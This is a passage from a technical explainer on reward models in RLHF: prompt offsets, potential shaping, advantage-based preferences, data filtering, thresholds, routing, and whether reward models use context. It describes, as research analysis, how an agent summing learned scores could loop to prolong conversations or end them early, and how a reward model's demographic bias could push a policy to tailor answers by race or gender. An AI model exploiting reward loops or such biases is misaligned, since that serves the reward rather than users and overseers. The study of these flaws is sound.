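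In the painkiller conversation, let G have a potential of 3 and every other context a potential of zero. Each response in G then loses 3 points, as in the shifted column above, and asking who the medicine is for gains 3. Asking first still leads to a total of 3, but its first-turn reward is now 3 instead of 0, so labelers who judge the immediate reward would prefer asking 88 percent of the time instead of 27 percent. Shaping can therefore change choices between responses to the same prompt, even though it preserves the best plan. A prompt offset can change the best plan without affecting those choices.

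When responses don't affect later contexts, adding the offsets has the same average effect as shaping, with each context's potential equal to minus the expected total of the offsets from that point on. This agrees with the proof for independent contexts.

### Comparing whole conversations

Labelers can also compare two whole conversations that start with the same prompt. Asking first and then giving the child's dose earns 3 in total, while giving the adult dose and then correcting it earns 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labelers prefer the first conversation 73 percent of the time. Under the shifted rewards they would prefer it only 12 percent of the time, so these judgments rule out the shift. Comparing the totals links the levels of F and G because the conversations pass through different later contexts.

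*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward leave each type of data the same. The data are sufficient for finding an optimal policy if all of those changes also leave the optimal policies the same. With unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons between whole trajectories from the possible starting states, the only such changes are potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state and changes to the reward for steps the agent can never reach. Neither affects the best policy in that environment. If labelers compared only conversations with the same opening prompt, the potential could also differ between opening prompts, but this wouldn't affect the best policy either, because the assistant doesn't choose the opening prompt.

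Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between arbitrary fragments of trajectories go further and determine the reward of every possible step. These include comparisons between single steps from different states, and between a step and an empty fragment, so the data goes well beyond same-prompt comparisons.

Whole-trajectory comparisons do require noisy labelers. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so it is the better choice only with the larger prize. Labelers who always pick the better outcome would rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their choices don't show whether to gamble.

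According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), researchers have extended reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization to whole conversations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) tested the idea on simulated educational dialogues, with a language model supplying all the preferences. Every method trained on judgments of whole conversations beat the single-turn baselines. One suggested reason is that a single turn's effect on the rest of the conversation is hard to judge from that turn alone. The baselines might have lost for that reason even with the right offset, so the experiment doesn't measure the offset's effect.

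### If labelers judge where a reply leads

So far, labelers have judged only the immediate reward of a reply. They might instead consider where the reply is likely to lead. Let Q\*(x,y) be the reward for response y plus the expected total reward afterwards if the assistant continues as well as possible, and let V\*(x) be the largest Q\* in context x. The optimal advantage is

A\*(x,y) = Q\*(x,y) − V\*(x)

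The advantage is zero for the best response and negative for any other. In the first turn of the painkiller conversation, giving the adult dose has a Q\* of 1 + 1 = 2 and asking has a Q\* of 0 + 3 = 3. Their advantages are −1 and 0, so labelers who judge advantage prefer asking 73 percent of the time. V\*(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, as any prompt offset does. The assistant doesn't need it, because picking the response with the highest advantage in each context gives the best plan.

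Knox and colleagues call this the regret model, since regret is the negative of the advantage. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the set of optimal policies. In a simulated delivery task, they also found that regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards within each segment did. The task was a simple grid in which people could see good and bad moves fairly easily, but a labeler who compares two replies in a chat has to guess how the user will respond.

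The undetermined level matters if a developer treats a learned advantage as a reward and adds it up over many turns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that this would be harmless if the advantages were exact. The best score in every state would be zero, so no plan could do better than picking the best response each time. Exact advantages are a form of potential shaping with V\* as the potential. But comparisons don't force the best learned score to be zero, and small errors in its level add up. If an agent can return to an earlier state with a positive total score, it can repeat the loop forever and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has an incentive to finish even when it should carry on.

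A test of this used 90 small grid worlds and 1,080 training runs. In 75 runs, adding up the learned scores performed differently from picking the highest-scoring action at each step. The sign of the best loop's total score and whether the right policy ends the task together predicted the better method in 73 of those 75 runs. A chat model that adds up scores over a conversation could similarly learn to prolong conversations or cut them short for reasons unrelated to what labelers preferred.

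An obvious correction is to shift the scores so that the best one in each state is zero. In the grid worlds, this removed any difference between the two methods. However, Knox and colleagues advise against it in general, since it can change the best policy if labelers judged immediate reward. In the painkiller conversation, the correction would make the first-turn rewards 0 for giving the adult dose and −1 for asking, and set the best reward in F and G to zero. Giving the adult dose at once would then total 0 and asking first would total −1, so the wrong plan would win. Whether the correction is right therefore depends on what the labelers were judging. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments on getting people to judge in one way or the other. It also reports that adding segment pairs that reveal a constant shift led to near-optimal behavior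 more often.

Knox and colleagues apply the same analysis to the training of InstructGPT and similar chat models. These pipelines treat a whole reply as one action and optimize each turn separately, giving later turns no weight. If labelers judged immediate reward, the assistant in our example therefore gives the adult dose at once. If they judged advantage, the same training finds the best plan for the whole conversation. The offset has no effect in either case, because the training never adds up scores across turns.

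Advantages also depend on how users behave. Suppose that after launch, 70 percent of users leave when the assistant asks a question, for a reward of zero. Asking is then worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average, less than the 2 from answering at once, but the learned advantages still favor asking. With separate rewards for each turn, a developer could recalculate which action is better. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, data that depend on the reward only through Q-values, as advantages do, place no constraint on the expected reward of a step whose consequences have changed.

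### Filtering responses from many prompts

Developers also use reward models to select training data. Suppose a developer keeps the best two of the four painkiller answers. With the original rewards, the detailed hospital answer ranks first with 3, and the two brief answers tie for second with 1. If we add 10 to both rewards in the homework app, the developer keeps both of the app's answers, including the detailed one, which is the worse answer for a child.

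In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this matters. They pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores, and averaged the human ratings of those responses. Their main data came from HelpSteer, in which people rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4.

Their training experiment rests on a way of splitting the error. Let a prompt have n responses with scores rⱼ and ratings hⱼ, let eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ be the errors, and let a bar denote an average over the prompt's responses. Then

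(1/n) Σⱼ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σⱼ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

The first term on the right measures errors in the score differences between responses, so an offset doesn't affect it. The second measures the error in the prompt's average score. If the ratings are 3 and 1 and the scores are 13 and 11, the first term is zero and the second is 100.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three sets of models, using the same base models, training responses and number of updates for each. The first set used the full loss. For the second, they permuted the average ratings, so that each prompt's target level came from another prompt. The third had no target for the level. They trained on 5,239 prompts with four responses each, using two model sizes and five random seeds per condition. They tested the models on 1,123 other prompts.

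| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gain of correct over omitted means | 0.095 | 0.118 |
| Rating gain of correct over permuted means | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| Within-prompt accuracy, correct means | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Within-prompt accuracy, omitted means | 74.2% | 76.1% |

All four gains were positive for every seed, and their confidence intervals excluded zero. The models without a target for the score level ranked responses to the same prompt most accurately but selected worse responses from the pool, so a developer who chose a data filter by within-prompt accuracy would have picked one of these models.

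A second experiment used pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, a later dataset. At the larger size, the correct-mean model selected responses rated 0.078 points higher than the permuted-mean model's, 0.060 higher than the omitted-mean model's and 0.180 higher than a Bradley-Terry model's. But in this experiment the correct-mean model also ranked responses within prompts better than the permuted-mean and omitted-mean models did, so its advantage may not come only from the level.

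Conversely, a judge's scores can agree with reference labels overall and still be a poor guide to which response to a prompt is best. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a language-model judge used to pick the best of four responses on 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. The judge achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

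### Why an unconstrained level can carry information

The correct-mean models learned from absolute ratings, which same-prompt comparisons don't provide. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested six published reward models, three of which had learned from pairwise comparisons. They had two other language models write 12 reference responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, then subtracted the average score of those responses from every candidate's score. This preserves all rankings within prompts, so it should have done no harm if the score levels were arbitrary.

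| Reward model | Trained on | Share of selection replaced | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 50% | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Comparisons | 50% | −0.264 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 38% | −0.148 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 31% | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 28% | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | −0.066 |

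Subtracting the levels made every selection worse. Selecting by the original scores gave average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. For the first model in the table, subtraction replaced half of the selected responses, which had an average rating of 3.31, with responses that averaged 2.65. The loss occurred at every selection share from 10 to 70 percent. Subtraction also lowered the percentage of selected responses that passed an automatic check of instruction following, by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it lowered the content score for five of the six models.

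So the comparison-trained models had useful prompt levels even though their loss did not constrain those levels. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) offers two explanations, both of which it calls speculation. Training data usually contain many prompts with few responses each, which may push a pretrained model toward a single scale because this helps it generalize. Or labelers may dislike some responses, such as refusals, on almost any prompt, which gives different prompts a common low point.

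Their own experiment shows that the levels are far from random. They sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and averaged the scores that each of three Bradley-Terry reward models gave them. A linear model given only a numerical summary of the prompt predicted these averages on new prompts. It explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance for one reward model, 29 to 45 percent for another and 22 to 44 percent for the third. Within a single category of prompts it often did worse, and for some math and instruction-following prompts it did no better than predicting the mean.

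But predictable levels aren't always useful. Differences between prompts accounted for 26 percent of the variance in human ratings on HelpSteer and about zero on HelpSteer2. Yet they accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the six models' scores on HelpSteer2. Most of the published models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested also gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, with no clear corresponding difference in human ratings. These results support Zhao's warning against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. On HelpSteer, however, discarding the levels was worse than keeping them.

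A prompt's average score also depends on how good the sampled responses are, so it isn't a pure offset. Subtracting it favors responses that are better than usual for their prompt, even if most responses to that prompt are poor. The size of the loss also depended on which models wrote the reference responses. HelpSteer had only one rating per response, which makes the ratings noisy.

Finally, better selection didn't lead to a better model in the only test of this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one policy on data selected by the original scores and another on data selected by the centered scores. The two training sets differed considerably, but neither of two language-model judges preferred one policy over the other. The judges were often inconsistent when the order of the responses changed, so they could have missed a real difference.

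A more direct approach is to train scores for comparison across prompts. *WildReward* (2026) does this using signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in users' conversations. On 948 responses with positive or negative feedback, it did significantly better than Bradley-Terry reward models. But in the *Poolwise* test, it selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, near the low end of the range for the six models above.

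### Fixed thresholds

Suppose a system sends an answer if its score exceeds 2, and otherwise hands the question to a person. With the original rewards, it sends the detailed painkiller answer in the hospital tool and no answer in the homework app. If we add 10 to every score in the app, it sends any answer there, including the one least suitable for a child. Some systems use a similar rule to save computation. In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025), a small model drafts each step of a solution, and a reward score determines whether to keep the step or have a larger model write it.

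*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct, and recommends a separate calibration step before using scores for routing or safety decisions. Calibration requires absolute labels, such as whether each answer was acceptable. It also requires inputs besides the score, because after the shift the child's detailed answer scores 10 and the nurse's scores 3, and any increasing function of the score will keep them in that order.

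Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a score threshold set on one dataset can keep a much larger share of responses on another. For each of six reward models, they set a threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half, but 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The responses in the two datasets came from different sources, so part of the change may reflect real differences in quality.

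Same-prompt comparisons can sometimes replace the threshold. If labelers compare handing the question over with the other responses, the system can send an answer when its reward is higher than the handover's in the same context. The brief painkiller answer is such a handover, and the detailed answer has a higher reward in the hospital tool but not in the homework app, whatever the offsets. A developer who wants to account for staff time needs a nonzero margin, which means the same thing in every context only if the reward gaps have a common unit.

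### Routing prompts to models

A router decides which of several language models should answer a prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict the average reward that each model would earn on the prompt, then choose the model with the highest value of

predicted reward − λ · cost

where λ sets the price of computation. Suppose a small model has a predicted reward of 1.5 and a cost of 0.2, after multiplying by λ, and a large model has 2.5 and 0.8. The large model wins by 1.7 to 1.3. An offset of 10 makes it 11.7 to 11.3, so the choice is the same. The router is in effect a policy whose responses are models, and the proof for independent contexts applies to it.

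Each predictor must learn an offset that the comparisons leave arbitrary, but the offset cancels when two predictors trained on the same prompts with the same settings are compared. This is because the method uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression whose predictions depend linearly on the rewards it learns from. The difference between two predictions is therefore the same as the prediction of one regression trained on the difference in rewards, which doesn't contain the offset, however erratic it is. If a developer later adds a model and trains its predictor on other prompts, the offset no longer cancels exactly, and unpredictable offsets could distort the choice of model.

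In the experiments, the router chose among five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than always using one model or choosing at random. For two of the three reward models, it also beat a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for it. The same reward models supplied both the training targets and the test scores, so these results don't show that people would prefer the answers. On multiple-choice questions with known answers, where no reward model was involved, the router also did better than the baselines that weren't given each prompt's category.

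The offset matters for a router that tries the cheapest model first and moves to a larger one only if the score is too low. It also matters when a developer assigns a limited number of expert reviews to the prompts with the lowest predicted rewards, since some of those prompts may just have low offsets rather than poor answers.

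## Why can a model fit every comparison and still ignore the context?

A reward model that ignores the context gives two responses the same reward gap under every prompt. It can still fit an entire preference dataset, because labelers usually judge each pair of responses under only one prompt. The data then contain no direct evidence of how the gap should change with context.

### The interaction is a difference of two reward gaps

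Take two responses, y and y′, and two contexts, x and x′, and subtract the reward gap in one context from the gap in the other:

[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] − [r(x′,y) − r(x′,y′)]

= [c(x,y) − c(x,y′)] − [c(x′,y) − c(x′,y′)]

The prompt offset cancels inside each bracket. The response effects add b(y) − b(y′) to both brackets, so subtracting one bracket from the other cancels them and leaves only the interaction. In the painkiller example, the difference is 2 − (−1) = 3. The odds that a labeler prefers the detailed answer D to the brief answer C are therefore e³ ≈ 20 times as high in the hospital tool as in the homework app.

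Each bracket is a gap within one prompt, so same-prompt comparisons are enough to determine the interaction, provided labelers judge the same contrast in both contexts. With 100 judgments of D against C in each context, the standard error is about 0.31 for the hospital gap, 0.23 for the app gap and 0.38 for the difference between the two gaps. If all 200 judgments came from the hospital, the standard error of the hospital gap would fall to about 0.22, but the difference would be unknown.

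The contrast can also be indirect, because gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If labelers in the app prefer C to a flat refusal by a gap of 2 and D to the refusal by a gap of 1, the gap between D and C must be −1.

### Two rewards that fit the same data

Now suppose labelers compare D with C only in the hospital. "D is better everywhere" and "D is better in the hospital" are both consistent with their choices:

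| Reward function | Gap in H | Gap in K | Average loss in H | Average loss in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D is better everywhere | 2 | 2 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| D is better in H only | 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

The last column would distinguish the two functions, but it requires judgments from the app. Training minimizes only the loss in H, which is the same for both functions and for any other function with a gap of 2 there.

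Under a reward that ignores the context, the optimal policy still varies with context because the reference policy already varies with the prompt. Suppose the reference policy gives the detailed answer 10 percent of the time in the app, and β = 1. If the reward gap is 2 in both contexts, the optimal policy gives the detailed answer in the app 45 percent of the time. With the correct gap of −1, it does so 4 percent of the time. The first reward pushes the policy toward detail in both contexts, so the app gets less detail than the hospital only if the reference policy already gave it less.

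### Why response pairs seldom repeat

A preference dataset might contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but there are vastly more possible responses. Two responses to a question about painkillers are unlikely to appear again under a question about tax, or even under the same question in another app. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that training can therefore reduce the loss by widening the reward gap between the two responses in each pair while ignoring the prompts.

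If every response appears under one prompt only, a reward that ignores prompts can in fact fit as well as the true one. Let x(y) be the prompt that y answers in the dataset, and define

g(y) = r(x(y), y)

This function g takes only the response as input, yet it reproduces every reward gap in the data. Stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" recur under many prompts, but g can still fit if labelers compare the refusal with a different response each time, because the scores of those other responses can be adjusted to match the gaps. The data rule out g only when the same pair of responses recurs with a different gap, or when a chain of comparisons across several prompts leads back to its starting response and the gaps don't add up to zero.

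Training can favor a reward model that uses the prompt even if no response appears in both contexts, as long as the model relies on features that different responses share. Suppose labelers in the hospital compare D with C, as before, while labelers in the app compare D′ with C′, a detailed and a brief answer in words a child would use. The gaps are again 2 and −1. If the model's only response feature is the amount of detail and it ignores the prompt, it must use the same weight on detail in both contexts. With equal amounts of data from each, the best single gap is 0.30, which predicts that labelers choose the detailed answer 57 percent of the time in each context and gives an average loss of 0.68. Using the prompt to vary the weight with the context lowers the average loss to 0.47.

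A large language model has many more features, including how difficult the vocabulary is. It could reward detail in technical language and penalize detail in simple language, which would fit both contexts without using the system prompt. This shortcut would also work on held-out comparisons of the same sort, so ordinary validation wouldn't expose it. It would fail when the policy gave a child the technical answer D, because the reward model would score D as if a nurse had asked.

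### Reward gaps after a prompt swap

Mao and colleagues tested how much the prompt affects the scores of QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model, on two of its training datasets. They calculated the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses under the original prompt, then again under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centered around their original values, so most of each gap came from the responses regardless of the prompt.

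The right gap under a random prompt is unclear. If the prompt asks for a poem about snow, both painkiller answers are useless, and a labeler might reasonably pick the clearer one or choose at random. A persistent gap is clearly a mistake only if the new prompt should reverse the preference, as moving from the hospital to the homework app does, and random prompts will seldom do that.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the test also misses any change that affects both responses equally. If a wrong prompt lowers both scores by the same amount, the drop is only a prompt offset and doesn't change the gap between them.

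One test replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction and examined the models' scores themselves instead of the gaps between them. Across HelpSteer prompts, the correlation between models' average scores and average human ratings dropped from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The models therefore use the prompt to judge how good a set of responses is overall, but that doesn't ensure that they can tell which response suits which context.

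### Splitting a gap into two parts

Mao and colleagues divide the reward into a prompt-free part, r₂(y), which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, r₁(x,y), which also depends on the prompt. In terms of gaps,

Δr(x,y,y′) = Δr₁(x,y,y′) + Δr₂(y,y′)

The prompt-free part resembles the response effect, but their convention averages preferences instead of rewards. They choose the prompt-free gap so that, once they subtract it, neither response has an advantage on average:

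average over prompts of σ(Δr(x,y,y′) − Δr₂(y,y′)) = ½

This condition, derived from information theory, makes the prompt-related preference carry as much information as possible while sharing none with the preference that remains after averaging over prompts. The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a binary search finds the solution without training a second model.

In the painkiller example, if both contexts are equally common, the prompt-free gap Δr₂ is 0.5, because σ(1.5) and σ(−1.5) average to one half. The prompt-related gaps are 1.5 in the hospital and −1.5 in the app, which agrees with the earlier split into a response effect and an interaction. If three-quarters of the requests came from the hospital, the prompt-free gap would be 1.43, while the weighted average of the total gaps (2 and −1) would be 1.25.

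Averaging preferences rather than rewards prevents a few extreme rewards from dominating the result. Mao and colleagues imagine a response worth a million on 0.1 percent of prompts and 0 on the rest. A second response is worth 0 on those prompts and 1 on all the others. The first has an average reward of 1,000 and the second 0.999, but the second is better on 99.9 percent of prompts.

The average should cover the prompts that could have produced both responses, with each prompt weighted by how likely it was to produce them. A developer can calculate those weights if the responses came from a model whose probabilities are available. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts. The result depends on how the weight is divided. If the original prompt gets all of it, the entire gap counts as prompt-free.

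Labelers never judged the responses under the substituted prompts, so the reward model's gaps there are extrapolations. The split therefore describes what a particular model has learned, not how the labelers' preferences would vary with the prompt. Two models that fit the same comparisons perfectly could split them differently.

### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which comparisons to train on at each step. They calculate the prompt-free gap of the preferred response over the rejected one, divide the pairs into a low group and a high group, and update the model on the low group. The high group goes back into the pool for a limited number of later chances. They reason that a pair with a high gap either fits well already, so training on it adds little, or would strengthen a preference unrelated to the prompt.

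They first tried this on data with a deliberate length bias, selecting pairs from SHP, a public preference dataset, so that the preferred response was longer 80 percent of the time. They trained reward models with 1 billion parameters on these pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly for pairs in which labelers preferred the longer response and fell for the others, as it would if the model had learned to favor length. Selecting pairs by their prompt-free gap prevented this and raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 50.6 to 55.8 percent.

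In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues added a copy of each pair in half of the SHP data, with an extra instruction in the prompt and the opposite label. No reward that ignores prompts can fit both versions of a pair. The instruction asked for the shortest possible answer if labelers had preferred the longer response, and for the longest possible answer if they had preferred the shorter one.

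| Training data and method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, ordinary training | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| With reversed copies, ordinary training | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| With reversed copies, selected pairs | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |

The reversed copies contain the overlap that identifies an interaction, but ordinary training on them made the model worse. The gaps between its scores for paired responses were mostly independent of the prompt, and they favored the responses that the original labelers had rejected. So a model can fail to learn an interaction even when the data identify it.

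Selecting pairs recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not because the model learned to use the extra instruction. Mao and colleagues explain that their method favored the original pairs, which were harder to learn than the reversed copies. RewardBench doesn't test whether the model scores the shorter response higher when the prompt asks for one, so a model that just learned less from the reversed copies could get the same result.

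They also ran the method on 300,000 ordinary comparisons from a public collection. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy for two base models and includes results for RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial prompt-response pairs to the data.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 66% | 70% | 75% |

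With the Llama model, the largest gains were in safety, from 67 to 81 percent, and reasoning, from 78 to 89 percent. Policies also improved in a further experiment, in which reward models trained on SHP chose the preferred and rejected responses for direct preference optimization. The resulting policy had a length-corrected win rate of 40.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The win rate was 30.5 percent with ordinary reward training and 39.5 percent with RRM.

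These gains over ordinary training are substantial, but RewardBench compares responses to one prompt at a time, so a model could score higher by relying less on length without getting better at adapting to context. Mao and colleagues also warn that a sum of two parts may not suit every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part directly as a score.

### Removing the question

A more drastic test is to delete the prompt. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using reward models that score solutions to math problems. These models learned from labels of whether a solution or step was correct, not from pairwise preferences, but their training data can have the same weakness because a worked solution normally appears under only one question.

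The researchers had a language model write several solutions to each problem and picked the one that a reward model scored highest. They repeated this after removing the question from the reward model's input, and again after shuffling the questions so that each solution appeared with the wrong question. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four math benchmarks. "No selection" means the language model answered without a reward model.

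| Reward model and number of solutions | No selection | Original question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scores the final result, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

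With the question removed, the larger Skywork model kept 2.8 of its 3.0 points of improvement, and the Llama model that scores final results kept 7.4 of its 10.4 points. In a separate test, removing the question changed the ranking of solutions less than removing half of each solution's steps.

Wrong questions did more damage than missing ones. With the Llama models, choosing answers by their scores under a wrong question was slightly worse than not choosing at all. In tests of a smaller Skywork model, changing the numbers in a question altered the scores more than deleting the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. So the models do use the question when there is one. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers and shows what the problem was about, which would explain why a reward model can do well without the question and still give different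 scores when the question conflicts with the solution.

This kind of reconstruction is easier with math problems. But the detailed painkiller answer doesn't show whether a nurse or a child asked for it, and checking the answer for internal consistency wouldn't either.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this reconstruction as a training signal. They trained a decoder to predict a numerical summary of the prompt from the response alone, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that the response had strayed from the prompt. They then added the difference between the two responses' errors to the Bradley-Terry loss.

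To test the resulting reward model, they rewrote good responses into two longer versions, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted away from the question. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0 percent of the time, no better than chance. The model trained with the extra signal did so 64.2 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy on RewardBench was also higher, at 86.8 percent versus 83.2 percent for the ordinary model.

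Its accuracy on safety questions fell slightly, from 89.7 to 88.2 percent, even though Lu and colleagues switched the signal off in extreme cases. They explain that a refusal can look off topic when it is the right response. The painkiller example has the same problem. The brief answer has less information about the maximum dose than the detailed one, so a signal that rewards closeness to the question could score the detailed answer higher in the homework app too, even if it doesn't suit the person who asked.

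### Knowledge from pretraining

The argument so far assumes that every reward function that fits the data is equally plausible, but a reward model's knowledge from pretraining may make some more likely than others. If the model already represents whether an answer suits its audience, comparisons from the hospital might teach it to reward suitability. It could then score the brief answer higher in the homework app without any comparisons from that app.

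A small linear model shows when this would work. Its reward depends on two features, how detailed a response is and how well it suits the audience. In the hospital, the detailed answer has more of both. In the app, it still has more detail, but the brief answer suits the audience better. If every comparison comes from the hospital, the two features always change together, so the data determine only their combined contribution of 2.

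Gradient descent still has to choose some pair of weights. Starting from zero, it increases each weight in proportion to how much that feature differs between the two responses, so the feature with the larger difference gets most of the credit:

| Size of the difference, detail to suitability | Gap in H | Predicted gap in K | Predicted probability of preferring D in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
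| 1 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | −1.2 | 0.23 |

The correct values in the app are −1 and 0.27. A model in which suitability is the more prominent feature comes close, while one in which detail is more prominent gets the preference backwards. All three fit the hospital data equally well. This is only a rough picture, because fine-tuning a real network also changes its features, but it shows how pretraining can favor the right generalization even when the comparisons don't identify it.

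*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) provides direct evidence that a strong reward model can adapt its scores to the prompt. It tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by scoring identical responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic detail, such as the user's race or gender. The model gave systematically higher rewards under the white or male version. If this shift were equal for every response, it would be a prompt offset and would not affect the choice between them. But the model also scored responses higher under the prompts for which the policy had originally written them. That effect is an interaction, and it would encourage a policy to tailor its answers to the demographic detail.

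A reward model can change the gap between two responses' scores depending on context, even when nobody wants it to. What it learned in pretraining may include stereotypes about who should get which answer, as well as sensible ideas about what suits a nurse or a child. Hospital comparisons alone would do little to distinguish the stereotypes from the sensible ideas.

### How often the preference changes with the prompt

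A more demanding test keeps the responses the same and changes the prompt in ways that should change their ranking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 such cases covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each has four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality and other aspects of style. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that should make it the best of the four. In a case about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short, formal response is meant to fit a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one is meant to fit a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop.

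A reward model that ignored the prompts would pick the same response all four times and be right once, for an accuracy of 25 percent. On pairs it would score 50 percent, since each of the two responses should win under its own prompt. Zhou and Li tested 24 models and scoring methods, including these:

| Model | Accuracy on pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
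| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |

The Skywork model had the highest accuracy on pairs, but Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model, did slightly better on the best-of-four test, scoring 49.3 percent when asked to rank all the responses at once. The models in the last two rows are from the same family and share a base model. The separate reward model did better than the implicit reward of a policy trained by direct preference optimization, which scored only slightly above a scorer that ignores prompts.

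We can estimate how often a model reverses its preference correctly, meaning that it is right about a pair under both prompts. It can also be right under only one prompt or under neither. An accuracy of 70 percent means that the share of pairs it gets right under both prompts is 40 percentage points higher than the share it gets wrong under both. The Skywork model therefore reverses its preference correctly for between 40 and 70 percent of pairs. For the policy in the last row, the range is 11 to 55 percent.

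A model's scores can depend on the prompt even when its preference doesn't reverse. Suppose its gap in favor of the formal response is 2 under the legal prompt and 0.5 under the teenagers' prompt. The difference of 1.5 is an interaction in the right direction, but the response effect is so strong that the formal response wins under both prompts. RMGAP counts one success and one failure, the same as for a model with a gap of 2 under both prompts.

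Strong response effects are common in current reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added expressions of uncertainty to answers to factual and reasoning questions. Hedging is more useful when an answer is wrong than when it is right, so its value should depend on the question and answer together. But all five reward models tested tended to score a wrong answer higher without a hedge. Their accuracy in choosing correct answers fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer included a hedge.

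Accuracy on RMGAP also depended on how the prompts were worded. Zhou and Li wrote two paraphrases of each prompt, and the Skywork model ranked the four responses identically under all three versions only 58 percent of the time. Some errors may be due to the benchmark, since language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality checks. People inspected a fifth of the cases.

In other ways the benchmark is easier than the painkiller example. Its prompts were written to make clear which style the user wants, so a reward model can often succeed by matching the response to the request. In the painkiller example, the nurse and the child ask the same question, and the reward model has to infer from the system prompt how much detail is appropriate.

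## What if the prompt leaves out the context that matters?

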